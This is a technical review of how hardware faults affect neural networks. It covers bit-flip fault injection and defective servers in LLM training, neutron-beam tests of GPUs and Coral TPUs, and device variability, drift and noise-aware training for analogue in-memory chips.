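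The errors with the largest immediate effect often faded. In an attention block, each token has a query, a key and a value. For each token, the model compares queries with keys to set the proportions in which it mixes the values. Errors in the values or in the feed-forward block raised the loss sharply, but normalization (which rescales the numbers between blocks) and later correct updates gradually reduced the effect. Errors in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. The attention calculation turns even an enormous error into proportions between 0 and 1, so the results look ordinary while the model learns from the wrong tokens. Errors in the backward pass did similar damage almost wherever they occurred.

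The team then designed three protections. One calculates the queries and keys twice, and another checks for unusual changes in size after each block. The last multiplies the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping one to 1 makes the number much larger. After the multiplication, more of these bits are 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink the number, which does less harm.

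They tested the protections on models with the designs of Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2-1B, which have about 0.6 and 1 billion weights. Each run had 813 injections in 814 steps. With 10 corrupted values per injection, the final loss rose by these amounts:

| Protection | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | 0.0230 |
| Queries and keys calculated twice | 0.0169 | 0.0215 |
| Size check after blocks | 0.0144 | 0.0198 |
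| Gradient scaling | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| All three | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Gradient scaling alone removed at least 95% of the harm, while protecting the queries and keys removed 2% in one model and 7% in the other. Lasting errors in the forward pass therefore seem to matter much less than errors in the backward pass, at least when each injection corrupts only a few values. With 100,000 corrupted values, unprotected training broke down completely, and only the three protections together kept the loss close to normal. They slowed training by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen.

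### Where the results agree and clash

Defective servers show what real faults do, but there are few of them, and researchers can't choose where or when an error occurs. These servers had failed the provider's tests, so they may not represent defects that tests miss. Injecting faults allows thousands of controlled runs, but the results depend on the kind of fault assumed. Both kinds of study used small models, with at most 1.3 billion weights in the injection studies and about 8 billion on the defective servers.

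Tests on defective servers and fault-injection studies both show that many faults leave the final loss almost unchanged, that weights can drift while the loss looks normal, and that a minority of runs fail badly. But the gradient error on the defective servers never exceeded 5.1%, while the most harmful injected bit flips made the gradient many times too large. Injection studies that concentrate on such flips probably exaggerate the harm from an average defect, but they may represent the harm from rare severe defects reasonably well, such as those behind the failures on Node 6 and Node 10.

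The injection studies also disagree about the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found it robust, but Tyagi and colleagues found errors there among the most harmful, and Xia and colleagues found that errors in queries and keys did lasting damage. Altenbernd and colleagues changed far fewer values at a time than Xia and colleagues, and could easily have missed small lasting effects because their fault-free losses varied by about 0.006 between runs, more than ten times the variation in Xia and colleagues' final losses.

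Researchers also disagree about how training on many chips changes the effect of faults. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted them. Altenbernd and colleagues, who used one GPU, expect distributed training to make faults worse. Both may be right, because averaging reduces moderate errors but not infinite ones.

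The choice of fault also affects how well a protection seems to work. Altenbernd and colleagues developed a check that repeats a training step when the size of the weight updates jumps suddenly. In their own tests, it brought the loss back to normal. When Xia and colleagues tried it with 10 corrupted values per injection, it removed only about 40% of the rise in the loss. Both teams also switched the fault off while repeating a step, which is reasonable for a transient error but optimistic for a defective chip. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance detected 18 SDC incidents and could reproduce all of them on the same GPUs, which suggests permanent defects.

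### Whether training tolerates small errors

Training can be expected to tolerate some faults, because each gradient comes from a small sample of text and is already noisy, and because averaging, clipping and later updates limit the effect of an occasional error. The experiments confirm this for rare or small errors in stable training. But the same defective servers that did no harm with one learning rate ruined the result with another, so the experiments don't support a general claim that training corrects hardware faults. Timing also matters, because an error just before the end of training leaves no time to recover.

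A normal loss curve is weak evidence that the hardware worked correctly. The loss is a single average over many predictions, and very different weights can give nearly the same value. It also fluctuates from one batch of text to the next, which can hide a small error. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and the loss diverged only once.

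An abnormal training curve doesn't prove a hardware fault, because unstable settings can cause the same jumps on healthy chips. Weights that drift from those of a fault-free run are better evidence, but only if the fault-free run is exactly repeatable, as it was on Ma and colleagues' servers. Even then, the drift shows only that the hardware made an error, and the model may be no worse.

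## Exposing working chips to neutron beams

Engineers put a working chip in a particle beam, run a program on it and count the errors. Researchers who inject faults have to choose which bits to change, but particles in the beam can cause faults in any circuit in the chip, including schedulers and buffers that injection tools can't reach.

### How neutrons cause errors

Cosmic rays collide with atoms in the atmosphere and release neutrons, some of which reach the ground. A neutron has no electric charge, so it usually passes through a chip without effect. Occasionally it hits a nucleus and produces charged fragments, which leave a trail of charge in the silicon. The charge can flip a stored bit. In a logic circuit, it causes a brief pulse of current, which matters only if a storage cell captures the wrong value. Slow ("thermal") neutrons can also cause errors by reacting with boron-10, which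 some chips contain.

At sea level, about 13 high-energy neutrons per hour cross each square centimetre. The beam at ChipIR, a British facility for testing electronics, delivers about 3.5 million per second over the same area, with a similar range of energies. One minute in the beam equals 1,844 years of natural exposure, according to *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025).

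The chip runs the same program repeatedly, and researchers compare each output with that of a fault-free run. If the program stops responding, monitoring software restarts it. If the whole computer stops, a remote switch turns its power off and on again. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021) kept the error rate below one in 1,000 runs. At that rate, two neutrons hardly ever corrupt the same run, just as in nature, so the results can be scaled down to natural conditions.

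### From an error count to a failure rate

The total number of neutrons that cross each square centimetre during a test is the fluence, Φ. Dividing the number of errors *N* by the fluence gives the cross-section, σ. This is an area, and it can be pictured as a target on the chip where every neutron that hits causes an error. Multiplying it by the natural flux gives errors per hour, and multiplying again by a billion gives the rate in FIT:

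$$\sigma = \frac{N}{\Phi} \qquad\qquad \text{FIT} = \sigma \times 13 \times 10^9$$

Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested Google's Coral TPU, a small accelerator for cameras and other low-power devices. The average flux was 3.9 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, so an hour of testing gave a fluence of about 1.4 × 10^10. With MobileDet, a network that finds objects in images, the cross-section for silent errors was 54.85 × 10^−9 cm², or about 770 wrong outputs per hour of testing. The natural failure rate is then 54.85 × 10^−9 × 13 × 10^9, or about 713 FIT. At that rate, one device running continuously would produce a wrong output about once in 160 years, and 10,000 devices would produce one about every six days.

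This rate doesn't depend on how long the program takes, because a program that runs twice as long receives twice as many neutrons and has twice as many errors. The rate rises if the program uses more of the chip at once.

### Why error correction may not prevent missed objects

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, tested two older NVIDIA GPUs, the Tesla K40 from 2013 and the Tesla V100 from 2017. The networks they ran included Faster R-CNN and two versions of YOLO, which find and label objects in images. They called a silent error critical if it changed the objects or labels, and tolerable if it changed only the numbers behind them.

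With error-correcting codes (ECC) on, 61% of the silent errors in YOLOv1 on the K40 were critical, compared with 8% with ECC off. ECC also removed most of the errors, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that it made the network much less safe. The table sets the number of silent errors without ECC at 100 for each network.

| Network on the K40 | ECC | Silent errors | Share critical | Critical errors |
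|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | Off | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| YOLOv1 | On | 21 | 61% | about 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | Off | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | On | 13.6 | 25% | about 3 |

The totals with ECC on come from the team's shorter conference paper, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (2022). The longer paper instead describes the rate for YOLOv1 as 21% lower with ECC. If so, ECC would have increased critical errors sixfold, which is hard to believe. More plausibly, ECC removed about four in five silent errors in YOLOv1 and none of the critical ones. The apparent rise in critical errors from 8 to 13 may be chance, since they were rare without ECC.

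Experiments with matrix multiplication, which makes up 70–86% of the operations in these networks, suggest why. ECC protects the registers, caches and shared memory, where a flipped bit usually corrupts a single number, row or column of the result. A GPU divides the result into blocks and assigns them to groups of threads. ECC doesn't cover the circuits that schedule or synchronise those threads, and if a neutron disturbs them, a whole block may be wrong. Networks often tolerate one wrong number but are more likely to miss an object when a whole block is wrong. ECC therefore mostly removes errors that would have done little harm.

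ECC also increased the rate of crashes and other detected failures by up to 30%, because uncorrectable errors stop the program. These failures were more common than silent errors in every network tested.

The 61% figure is an extreme case, from the older GPU and the simplest network. On the V100 with ECC on, 21% of silent errors in YOLOv3 were critical with 16-bit numbers and 27% with 32-bit numbers.

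### Mostly harmless errors in a small TPU

Rech Junior and colleagues tested four Coral TPUs for 241 hours in total, equivalent to about 30 million years of natural exposure. They first ran convolutions, the main operation in many image networks. In most of the faulty runs, only one number in the output was wrong. The Coral calculates with 8-bit whole numbers, and 91% of the errors changed a value by one, for example from 80 to 81.

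They then ran four complete networks. Inception v4 and ResNet-50 classify whole images, and the other two locate objects. The FIT values below follow from the measured cross-sections and a flux of 13 neutrons per hour.

| Network | Silent errors (FIT) | Share critical | Critical errors (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 235 | 0.06% | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 219 | 0.11% | 0.2 |
| MobileNet v2 | 716 | 0.69% | 5 |
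| MobileDet | 713 | 4.73% | 34 |

The paper itself gives about 270 FIT for ResNet-50, which doesn't quite match its cross-section. MobileNet and MobileDet have almost the same rate of silent errors, but MobileDet has about seven times as many critical ones. Rech Junior and colleagues suggest this is because MobileDet has half as many output values, so each matters more.

The errors were milder than on GPUs, probably because of how the chip multiplies matrices. A GPU runs a long sequence of instructions on many threads, so one fault can spread in many ways. The Coral does the same work with a single instruction in a systolic array, which needs much less scheduling that could go wrong. The 8-bit format also limits the damage because it has no exponent bits.

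Crashes were rare, but the beam hit only the accelerator, not the small computer that controlled it and held all the driver software. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Exploration of System-on-Chip with Multi-bit-width Accelerator*, exposed an accelerator together with its control processor. About 72% of the events in the accelerator were tolerable, and the processor was the part most likely to cause a critical error. A low failure rate for an accelerator alone may therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of the whole device.

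Coelho and colleagues later tested vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on the Coral. Critical errors were again rare. To find where they came from, the team ran parts of the networks separately in the beam, recorded the wrong results and fed them into the complete network in software. Errors in the main transformer layers were the most frequent but seldom changed the answer. In the first step, which converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, 15–20% of errors led to a wrong classification. Running this step more than once would protect against such errors with little extra computation.

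### A current data-centre chip in a proton beam

The GPUs in these studies are several generations old. More recently, Google tested its Trillium TPU with protons instead of neutrons to see whether such chips could work in satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes the test and presents it as the first published radiation test of a chip of this kind.

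While running a network of the type used for language models, the chip had one silent error (wrong data with no ECC alert) for every 14.4 to 20 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. The high-bandwidth memory had one error that ECC detected but could not correct for every 44 rad, so silent errors were two to three times as common. Google attributes most of the errors to logic and on-chip memory. This agrees with the GPU results, where faults that ECC does not cover caused most of the harm.

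Google estimates that a shielded satellite would receive about 150 rad a year, which would cause about nine silent errors per chip. It considers this acceptable for answering queries but says the effect on training needs more study. The paper gives no rate for sea level, and multiplying its cross-section by the natural neutron flux would give an unreliable estimate, because the beam had different particles and a different range of energies.

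Trillium's cross-section of 6 to 9 × 10^−9 cm² is smaller than those of all four networks in the table, but for similar reasons this does not show that Trillium is more robust than the Coral. Rech Junior and colleagues counted every change in the output, while Google's tests stopped at the first "significant" error.

### How well fault injection predicts beam results

The 2021 study by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compared failure rates measured in the beam with predictions from fault injection. The team used 15 programs on GPUs of the K40 and V100 generations and made each prediction in three steps:

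1. They ran small programs in the beam, each of which repeated one type of instruction, to measure how often that instruction fails. Another program measured the failure rate of the registers.
2. They injected faults into each full program to find the probability that a wrong result from an instruction, or a wrong bit in memory, would affect the output.
3. They combined these figures with measurements of how much of the GPU the program uses.

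The predicted rate is

$$\text{FIT}_{\text{predicted}} = \varphi\sum_i f_i\,P_i\,F_i \;+\; \sum_j b_j\,P_j\,M_j$$

Here *F* is the failure rate of instruction type *i*, *f* is its frequency in the program and *P* is the probability that an error reaches the output. The factor *φ* rises with the number of threads and instructions the GPU handles at once. The second sum covers memory failures in the same way, with *b* bits that each fail at rate *M*, and is close to zero when ECC is on.

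For silent errors, most predictions were within a factor of five of the measured rate. That is a wide margin for a product that has to stay below a fixed limit, since a predicted 10 FIT could really be 50, although the team considers it "sufficiently close". The largest errors were on the K40 without ECC, where the measured rate was 12 times the prediction for YOLOv2 and one-seventh of it for YOLOv3. Of 38 predictions, 25 were too low. The test was also easier than predicting the reliability of a new chip, because the failure rates of the instructions had themselves come from beam measurements.

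Predictions for crashes and other detected failures were far too low. The table shows how many times higher the measured rates were, on average:

| GPU | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| K40 | 120 | 629 |
| V100 | 60 | 46,700 |

The main proposed cause is that the injection tools can't reach many of the circuits where faults lead to crashes, such as the hardware scheduler and the connections between the GPU and the main processor. A later study of crashes in the beam, *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2022), likewise lists illegal memory accesses and interface errors among the likelier sources. Faults in circuits the tools can't reach can also cause silent errors, which may explain why predictions were worst for some programs that use the GPU inefficiently. These programs put little load on the arithmetic units, so faults elsewhere cause a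 larger share of their errors. Predictions of silent errors were generally better with ECC off, when memory faults, which are easier to model, dominate.

The type of fault injected also affects how closely the results match beam tests. In a 2022 study of YOLOv3, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected single bit flips, random values, and faults that changed the results of all 32 threads in a group. With 32-bit numbers, this mixture produced 8.66 times as many critical errors as single bit flips alone and came close to the share of critical errors seen in the beam. However, the team injected faults only while the network processed images that had already led to critical errors in the beam. Those images may be unusually sensitive to faults, which weakens the evidence from the close match.

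A more detailed model of the chip can also help. ISIS's *A comparison of beam testing and fault injection to predict soft errors* describes injecting 176,000 faults into a simulation of a chip's internal structures, which gave an accurate estimate of the rate of data corruption measured at ChipIR. But makers of AI chips seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to build such a model.

### Limits of beam tests

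A beam test shows that an error occurred but usually not where it began. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, ran an image classifier on an accelerator without special protection. In one test it labelled 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 as birds, although none showed a bird. The results arrived at the normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed no problem. The error lasted until the system reloaded the accelerator on schedule.

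All nine failures in that experiment began while a wide beam covered both the chip and the memory beside it, and none began while a narrower beam was aimed at the chip. The team used the wide beam later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation, so they couldn't tell whether the failures came from exposing the memory or from the accumulated radiation.

Beam time is also scarce. For a chip with a rate of 1 FIT, collecting 100 errors would take more than 100 hours at ChipIR, and the measured rate would still be uncertain by about 20% either way. Researchers therefore test few programs and settings. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply in two of six four-hour runs of a small network that kept learning in the beam. There was no time to run the version without learning for as long, so it is unclear whether learning contributed. NVIDIA, which uses beam results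 to decide how much error correction a design needs, reports that testing a complete PC is also difficult because a strong beam makes other components fail.

The results apply only to the chip and program tested. In the GPU experiments, the rate of silent errors differed more than tenfold between networks, and the registers of the K40 generation failed about ten times as often as those of the V100 generation. Newer chips aren't necessarily less sensitive, since according to Google's paper the long decline in sensitivity hasn't continued beyond the 5-nanometre manufacturing generation. To protect commercial secrets, the GPU studies give most failure rates only relative to one another, so readers can't convert them into FIT.

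The beam exposure was equivalent to 30 million years only in terms of neutron damage. The Coral TPUs had aged by just days or weeks, so the test did not show how their circuits would wear out. A sample of four chips is also too small to show how many of the thousands sold have manufacturing defects.

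## Device variability in chips that compute with analogue memory

In a digital chip, small electrical differences between transistors rarely matter, because every voltage within a certain range counts as the same 0 or 1. Chips that compute with analogue memory lack this margin. They use the conductance of a memory cell as a number, so a cell whose conductance is 5% too high holds a weight that is 5% too large. Even a chip that works as intended therefore produces different output from a golden run, so engineers instead measure how much accuracy a neural network loses on these chips and how much that loss varies from chip to chip.

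### How a memory array multiplies

Designers accept the inaccuracy because computing in analogue memory can save a great deal of energy. Read, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *NeuroSim V1.5* that memory access in AI processing uses more than five times as much energy as computation. An analogue array avoids much of this energy use by multiplying inside the memory that holds the weights.

The array is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. A phase-change cell contains a material that conducts well in its crystalline form and badly in its glassy form. A resistive cell forms or breaks a conducting path through an insulator. Both keep their state without power. To multiply a matrix by a vector:

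1. Programming circuits set the conductance *G* of each cell to represent one weight of the matrix.
2. Digital-to-analogue converters turn the inputs into voltages *V* on the rows.
3. Through each cell flows a current of *G* × *V*, by Ohm's law.
4. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into the same wire and add up.
5. An analogue-to-digital converter at the end of the column turns the total into a number.

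The current in column *i* is therefore

$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij}V_j$$

Suppose a column has two cells, with conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens and inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts. Each cell contributes 2 microamperes, so the total is 4. If the second cell's conductance is 22 microsiemens instead of 20, the total is 4.2 microamperes, which is 5% too high.

All the columns work at the same time. Conductance can't be negative, so some designs use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other. Most phase-change and resistive cells store only 1 to 4 bits reliably, so designers often split an 8-bit weight across several cells. Designs also differ in how they represent inputs. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM design that represents each input by the length of a fixed-voltage pulse.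 Its array has 512 rows and 512 columns, and a full multiplication takes 127 nanoseconds.

### Sources of error

| Source | What happens | Usual model |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cells | Nominally identical cells conduct differently | Normal distribution around each intended level |
| Programming error | A cell misses its target, by a different amount each time | Normal distribution, sometimes dependent on the weight |
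| Read noise | The current fluctuates while the chip computes | Random error that depends on conductance and reading time |
| Drift | Conductance changes after programming | Power of the elapsed time |
| Stuck cells | A cell stays at its lowest or highest conductance | Random choice of cells at a fixed rate |
| Wire resistance | Cells receive less voltage when large currents flow | Circuit calculation for the given weights and inputs |
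| Converter error | The converter rounds the total or cuts it off at a maximum | Rounding to a fixed number of levels |

Researchers model programming error in several ways. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, use a formula that an earlier team fitted to measurements from a 64-core phase-change chip. For a weight *W* in a column whose largest weight is *W*max, the error has a standard deviation of

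$$\sigma = c_0W_{\max} + c_1|W| + c_2\frac{|W|^2}{W_{\max}} + c_3\frac{|W|^3}{W_{\max}^2}$$

With the fitted constants, σ is 1.4% of *W*max for a weight of zero, about 5% for a weight half the maximum, and 11.7% for the largest weight. *CorrectNet* (2022) instead multiplies each weight by *e*^θ, where θ is a normally distributed random number, so the error is proportional to the weight. Other studies add errors of the same typical size to every weight. A network with a few very large weights will look more fragile under the first two models than under the third.

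Luquin and colleagues measured read noise on real phase-change devices. Cells with higher conductance had more noise in absolute terms but less relative to their signal. The team then simulated a column of the array in detail. Without read noise, the standard deviation of the error was 2.54% of the standard deviation of the correct results, and most of the error came from wire resistance. Read noise alone caused about the same amount of error, but the combined error was less than double, as expected for largely independent errors.

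Wire resistance, unlike the random sources of error, always produces the same error for the same weights and inputs. It is still hard to correct, because the voltage reaching a cell depends on which other rows are active at the time.

The converter needs enough levels for the largest possible total. With 128 rows, 1-bit inputs and 1-bit cells, the total can reach 128, for which Read and colleagues calculate that the converter needs 7 bits. With 2-bit cells, the total can reach 384, which requires 9 bits. They found that removing one bit reduced accuracy only slightly, which is useful because the converters already account for most of the energy and time an array needs.

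### Drift over one day

Phase-change cells typically lose conductance after programming, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If *t*₀ is the time of the first measurement,

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

Read and colleagues use the same law with the opposite sign in the exponent. Suppose ν is 0.05 and the first measurement is 20 seconds after programming. One day is 86,400 seconds, or 4,320 times as long, and 4,320^(−0.05) is about 0.66, so the cell has lost about a third of its conductance after a day. It would lose a third of the remainder after another factor of 4,320 in time, which is nearly 12 years.

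A common correction measures how far the array's output has fallen on average and multiplies later outputs by the inverse, here about 1.52. This is enough only if every cell has the same ν. After a day, a cell with ν = 0.04 still has 72% of its conductance and one with ν = 0.06 has only 60%, so rescaling leaves the first weight about 9% too large and the second 8% too small. The rescaling also magnifies any noise that hasn't shrunk along with the signal, such as rounding in the converter.

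The conductance of other kinds of cell may drift upwards or at random. Read and colleagues simulated VGG8, a small image classifier, and found that drift towards the lowest conductance did the most harm and drift towards the highest did the least. For the same drift exponent, a cell's conductance changes more when it starts high and falls than when it starts low and rises.

### Larger networks, harder tasks and stuck cells

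NeuroSim is a free program that simulates a neural network on an analogue chip. Its users can describe individual cells or enter the average and spread of the error for each possible column total. Read and colleagues used it to test four image classifiers on 1-bit resistive cells. The table shows how much the conducting cells had to vary before accuracy fell substantially.

| Network | Images | Variation |
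|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 20% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5% |
| Swin-T | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2% |

In the first three rows, the network and the task change together, so the results can't separate the effect of a larger network from the effect of a harder task. *CorrectNet* gives one reason depth might matter: each layer adds its own errors, and later layers can amplify those from earlier ones.

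ResNet-50 and Swin-T had the same task, and here the type of network clearly made a difference. Swin-T, a vision transformer, fell to 0% accuracy at 2% variation. Read and colleagues traced much of this to the size of the column totals. ResNet-50 replaces negative activations with zeros, which add no current. Swin-T has fewer zeros and larger weights, so more of its cells contribute to each total and their errors accumulate.

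At 2% device variation, using 32 rows at a time instead of 128 brought Swin-T close to its normal accuracy, but accuracy still fell quickly at higher variation. For Swin-T to tolerate as much variation as ResNet-50, the array could activate only 8 rows at a time. Swin-T then processed 278 images per second, against 378 for ResNet-50, and did less than a seventh as much computation per unit of chip area.

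Stuck cells did more damage than variation between cells or drift. Read and colleagues tested networks with up to 1.75% of cells stuck at high conductance and 9% at low conductance, which they consider realistic limits for resistive memory. ResNet-50 lost accuracy even at the lowest rates, and the two smaller networks tolerated only those rates, and not fully. This sensitivity is plausible because a stuck cell can be wrong by its whole range. If eight 1-bit cells store an 8-bit weight, a stuck cell in the highest position can change the weight by 128 out of 255. Cells that store 2 bits were about as sensitive as those that store 1.

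All these accuracies come from simulation. Read and colleagues also compared four array designs using more realistic data on column errors. The data for one design, which used resistive memory, came from a manufactured chip, and the data for the other three came from circuit simulations. The manufactured chip had the widest spread of errors. It lost about 2% more accuracy than the others on the small networks and could not run ResNet-50 accurately. Because the four designs used different kinds of memory, this comparison can't show whether circuit simulations are too optimistic. Even for the manufactured chip, the neural network ran in software, with random errors drawn from the measured distribution.

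### What an average can hide

Researchers usually evaluate analogue chips by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random error for every cell, measure the network's accuracy, and repeat this up to about 10,000 times, as if testing 10,000 copies of the chip. They then report the average accuracy.

Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, object that an average can settle on a stable value and still miss rare combinations of small errors that ruin the network. Their evidence comes from Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*. The team assumed that a check during programming keeps every weight within 0.03 of its target. They defined the worst case as the set of errors Δ*W* within this limit that gives the lowest accuracy:

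$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \text{accuracy}(W+\Delta W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i|\Delta W_i| \le 0.03$$

They searched for it with an optimisation program and compared the result with the worst of 100,000 random samples. The table gives accuracies in percent. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and images | No errors | Worst random sample | Worst case found by search |
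|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12 | 97.34 | 7.35 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 60.12 | 4.27 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14 | 88.77 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23 | 25.33 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75 | 43.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59 | 66.43 | 0.06 |

For VGG-16, the random samples took 218 days of computing and the search took less than three. The damaged networks' confidence scores were also little help in spotting errors. LeNet's average confidence was 0.90 for its wrong answers and 0.47 for its few correct ones.

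The search shows that such failures are possible but not how often they occur. If none of 100,000 random copies of LeNet scored below 97.34%, probably fewer than 3 in 100,000 real chips would, provided real errors are as independent as the simulated ones. For a chip to have 7% accuracy, errors in about 100,000 weights would need to form a harmful pattern, which would practically never happen if the errors were independent. But Yan and colleagues note that manufacturing variation can be correlated, both among neighbouring cells and across a chip. Their model leaves this out, so the random samples may underestimate the risk.

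The random samples already support a milder form of the objection. The accuracy of at least one simulated copy of ResNet-18 fell from 65% to 25% on Tiny ImageNet, which an average would not reveal. Yan and colleagues suggest measuring the accuracy of every chip after programming, rather than a random selection. This also covers correlated errors, although it can't show how the chip will perform after months of drift.

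Qin and colleagues accept that the worst case may be too rare to guide a design. They propose the *k*-th percentile performance (KPP), the accuracy that all but the worst *k*% of chips reach, and recommend a small *k* such as 1. With 10,000 simulated chips ranked from worst to best, KPP at *k* = 1 is roughly the accuracy of the hundredth chip. KPP is much easier to estimate than the worst case, but it places no limit on how badly the worst 1% perform, and a product with a million copies would have 10,000 such chips.

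### Checking the weights that matter most

Write-verify reduces programming error. The chip programs a cell, then alternates between reading its conductance and applying a correcting pulse until the conductance is close enough to the target. *SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) cites an earlier result that write-verify keeps weights within 3% of their targets and reduces accuracy by less than 0.5% on average. But the chip has to check each weight individually, so programming even ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, can take more than a week.

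SWIM verifies only the weights whose errors would do the most harm. At the end of training, a small change in any one weight hardly affects the loss to a first approximation, so the second derivative determines the damage:

$$\Delta \text{loss} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \text{loss}}{\partial w_i^2}\,(\Delta w_i)^2$$

One pass through the network gives all these derivatives and takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation. The chip first programs every weight without checking the result. It then verifies the most sensitive 5%, measures the network's accuracy, and repeats this with the next 5% until the accuracy is high enough. A weight's size would be a poor guide to which weights to verify, because it correlated little with the harm an error caused.

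In simulations, SWIM came close to the accuracy of full verification with 10% of the usual write cycles, which would cut a week of programming to about 17 hours. The difference in accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points for LeNet, less than 0.5 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and less than 3 on Tiny ImageNet. Further training on the chip could recover all the lost accuracy, but it needed 32 to 155 times as many write cycles as full verification.

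Qin and colleagues present SWIM as a remedy for rare failures, but they measured average accuracy in their tests. Across 3,000 simulated copies of LeNet, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.31 points without verification to 0.08 with SWIM. However, the weights that SWIM skips can miss their targets by any amount, so the theoretical worst case may be worse than with full verification.

Stricter verification improves the worst case. To keep the worst-case accuracy loss within 5 points, Yan and colleagues had to reduce the permitted error from 0.03 to 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet, which would make programming extremely slow. On Tiny ImageNet, worst-case accuracy stayed below 20% even with a limit of 0.001.

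### Training a network to tolerate noise

Noise-aware training prepares the network for device variability without changing the chip. At each step, the training program adds random errors to the weights, runs the network and calculates the gradients. It then removes the errors and applies the gradients to the clean weights. This gradually moves the weights to values where small errors affect the network's output less.

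Yan and colleagues tested whether this helps in the worst case. They also tried a stronger version that searches for the most harmful errors at every training step. The table gives worst-case accuracy in percent, again with errors of up to 0.03.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | Random errors | Most harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.35 | 18.58 | 98.26 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.27 | 63.71 | 67.09 |
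| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 32.84 | 34.84 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00 | 3.57 | 7.41 |

Only LeNet recovered almost completely. For ConvNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training on the most harmful errors added just 2 to 3 points over training on random errors, and it requires a new search for every batch of data. Training on the most harmful errors also allowed write-verify to be about 1.7 times less strict for the same worst-case result. Both methods need a new training run, so developers can't load an existing model onto the chip as it is.

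Qin and colleagues modify noise-aware training by capping the random errors at a set value, because rare large errors can dominate training without helping the worst 1% of chips. They say this consistently improves KPP and needs no extra hardware, but give no figures. *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025) notes that training exposes a network to only a finite number of noise samples. It instead proposes training the network with extra components that counteract the noise, then removing them. In simulations, this improved average performance by up to 46.71% over earlier methods.

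Random noise is also a poor model of some errors, such as those caused by wire resistance. Luquin and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and ALBERT, with normally distributed noise and then simulated them on IBM's arrays. Both models tolerated random errors fairly well, but their accuracy fell quickly towards 50%, the same as guessing on this task, as wire resistance increased. Measuring the average signal loss in advance and correcting each output for it made both models much more resilient.

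### Noise that changes over time

Noise-aware training usually assumes a fixed noise level, but the noise in a real chip changes with temperature and age. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, found that a network trained at one noise level lost accuracy as the noise moved away from that level. They added noise to the activations instead of the weights.

Their method varies the noise level itself. For each training image, it draws a new standard deviation and then uses it to generate the noise *x*:

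$$\sigma_{\text{var}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{train}},\,\theta) \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma_{\text{var}})$$

Here σ_train is the noise measured on the chip, θ controls how much the level varies, and α corrects a shift this variation causes. The best θ was roughly 0.4 times σ_train.

The team reports that robustness rose from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet. To calculate these scores, which are not accuracies, the team measured accuracy at many noise levels and compared the area under the resulting curve with that under an ideal curve, for which they trained a separate network at every level. A score of 97.3% therefore means that one network did nearly as well as a set of networks each trained for a single noise level.

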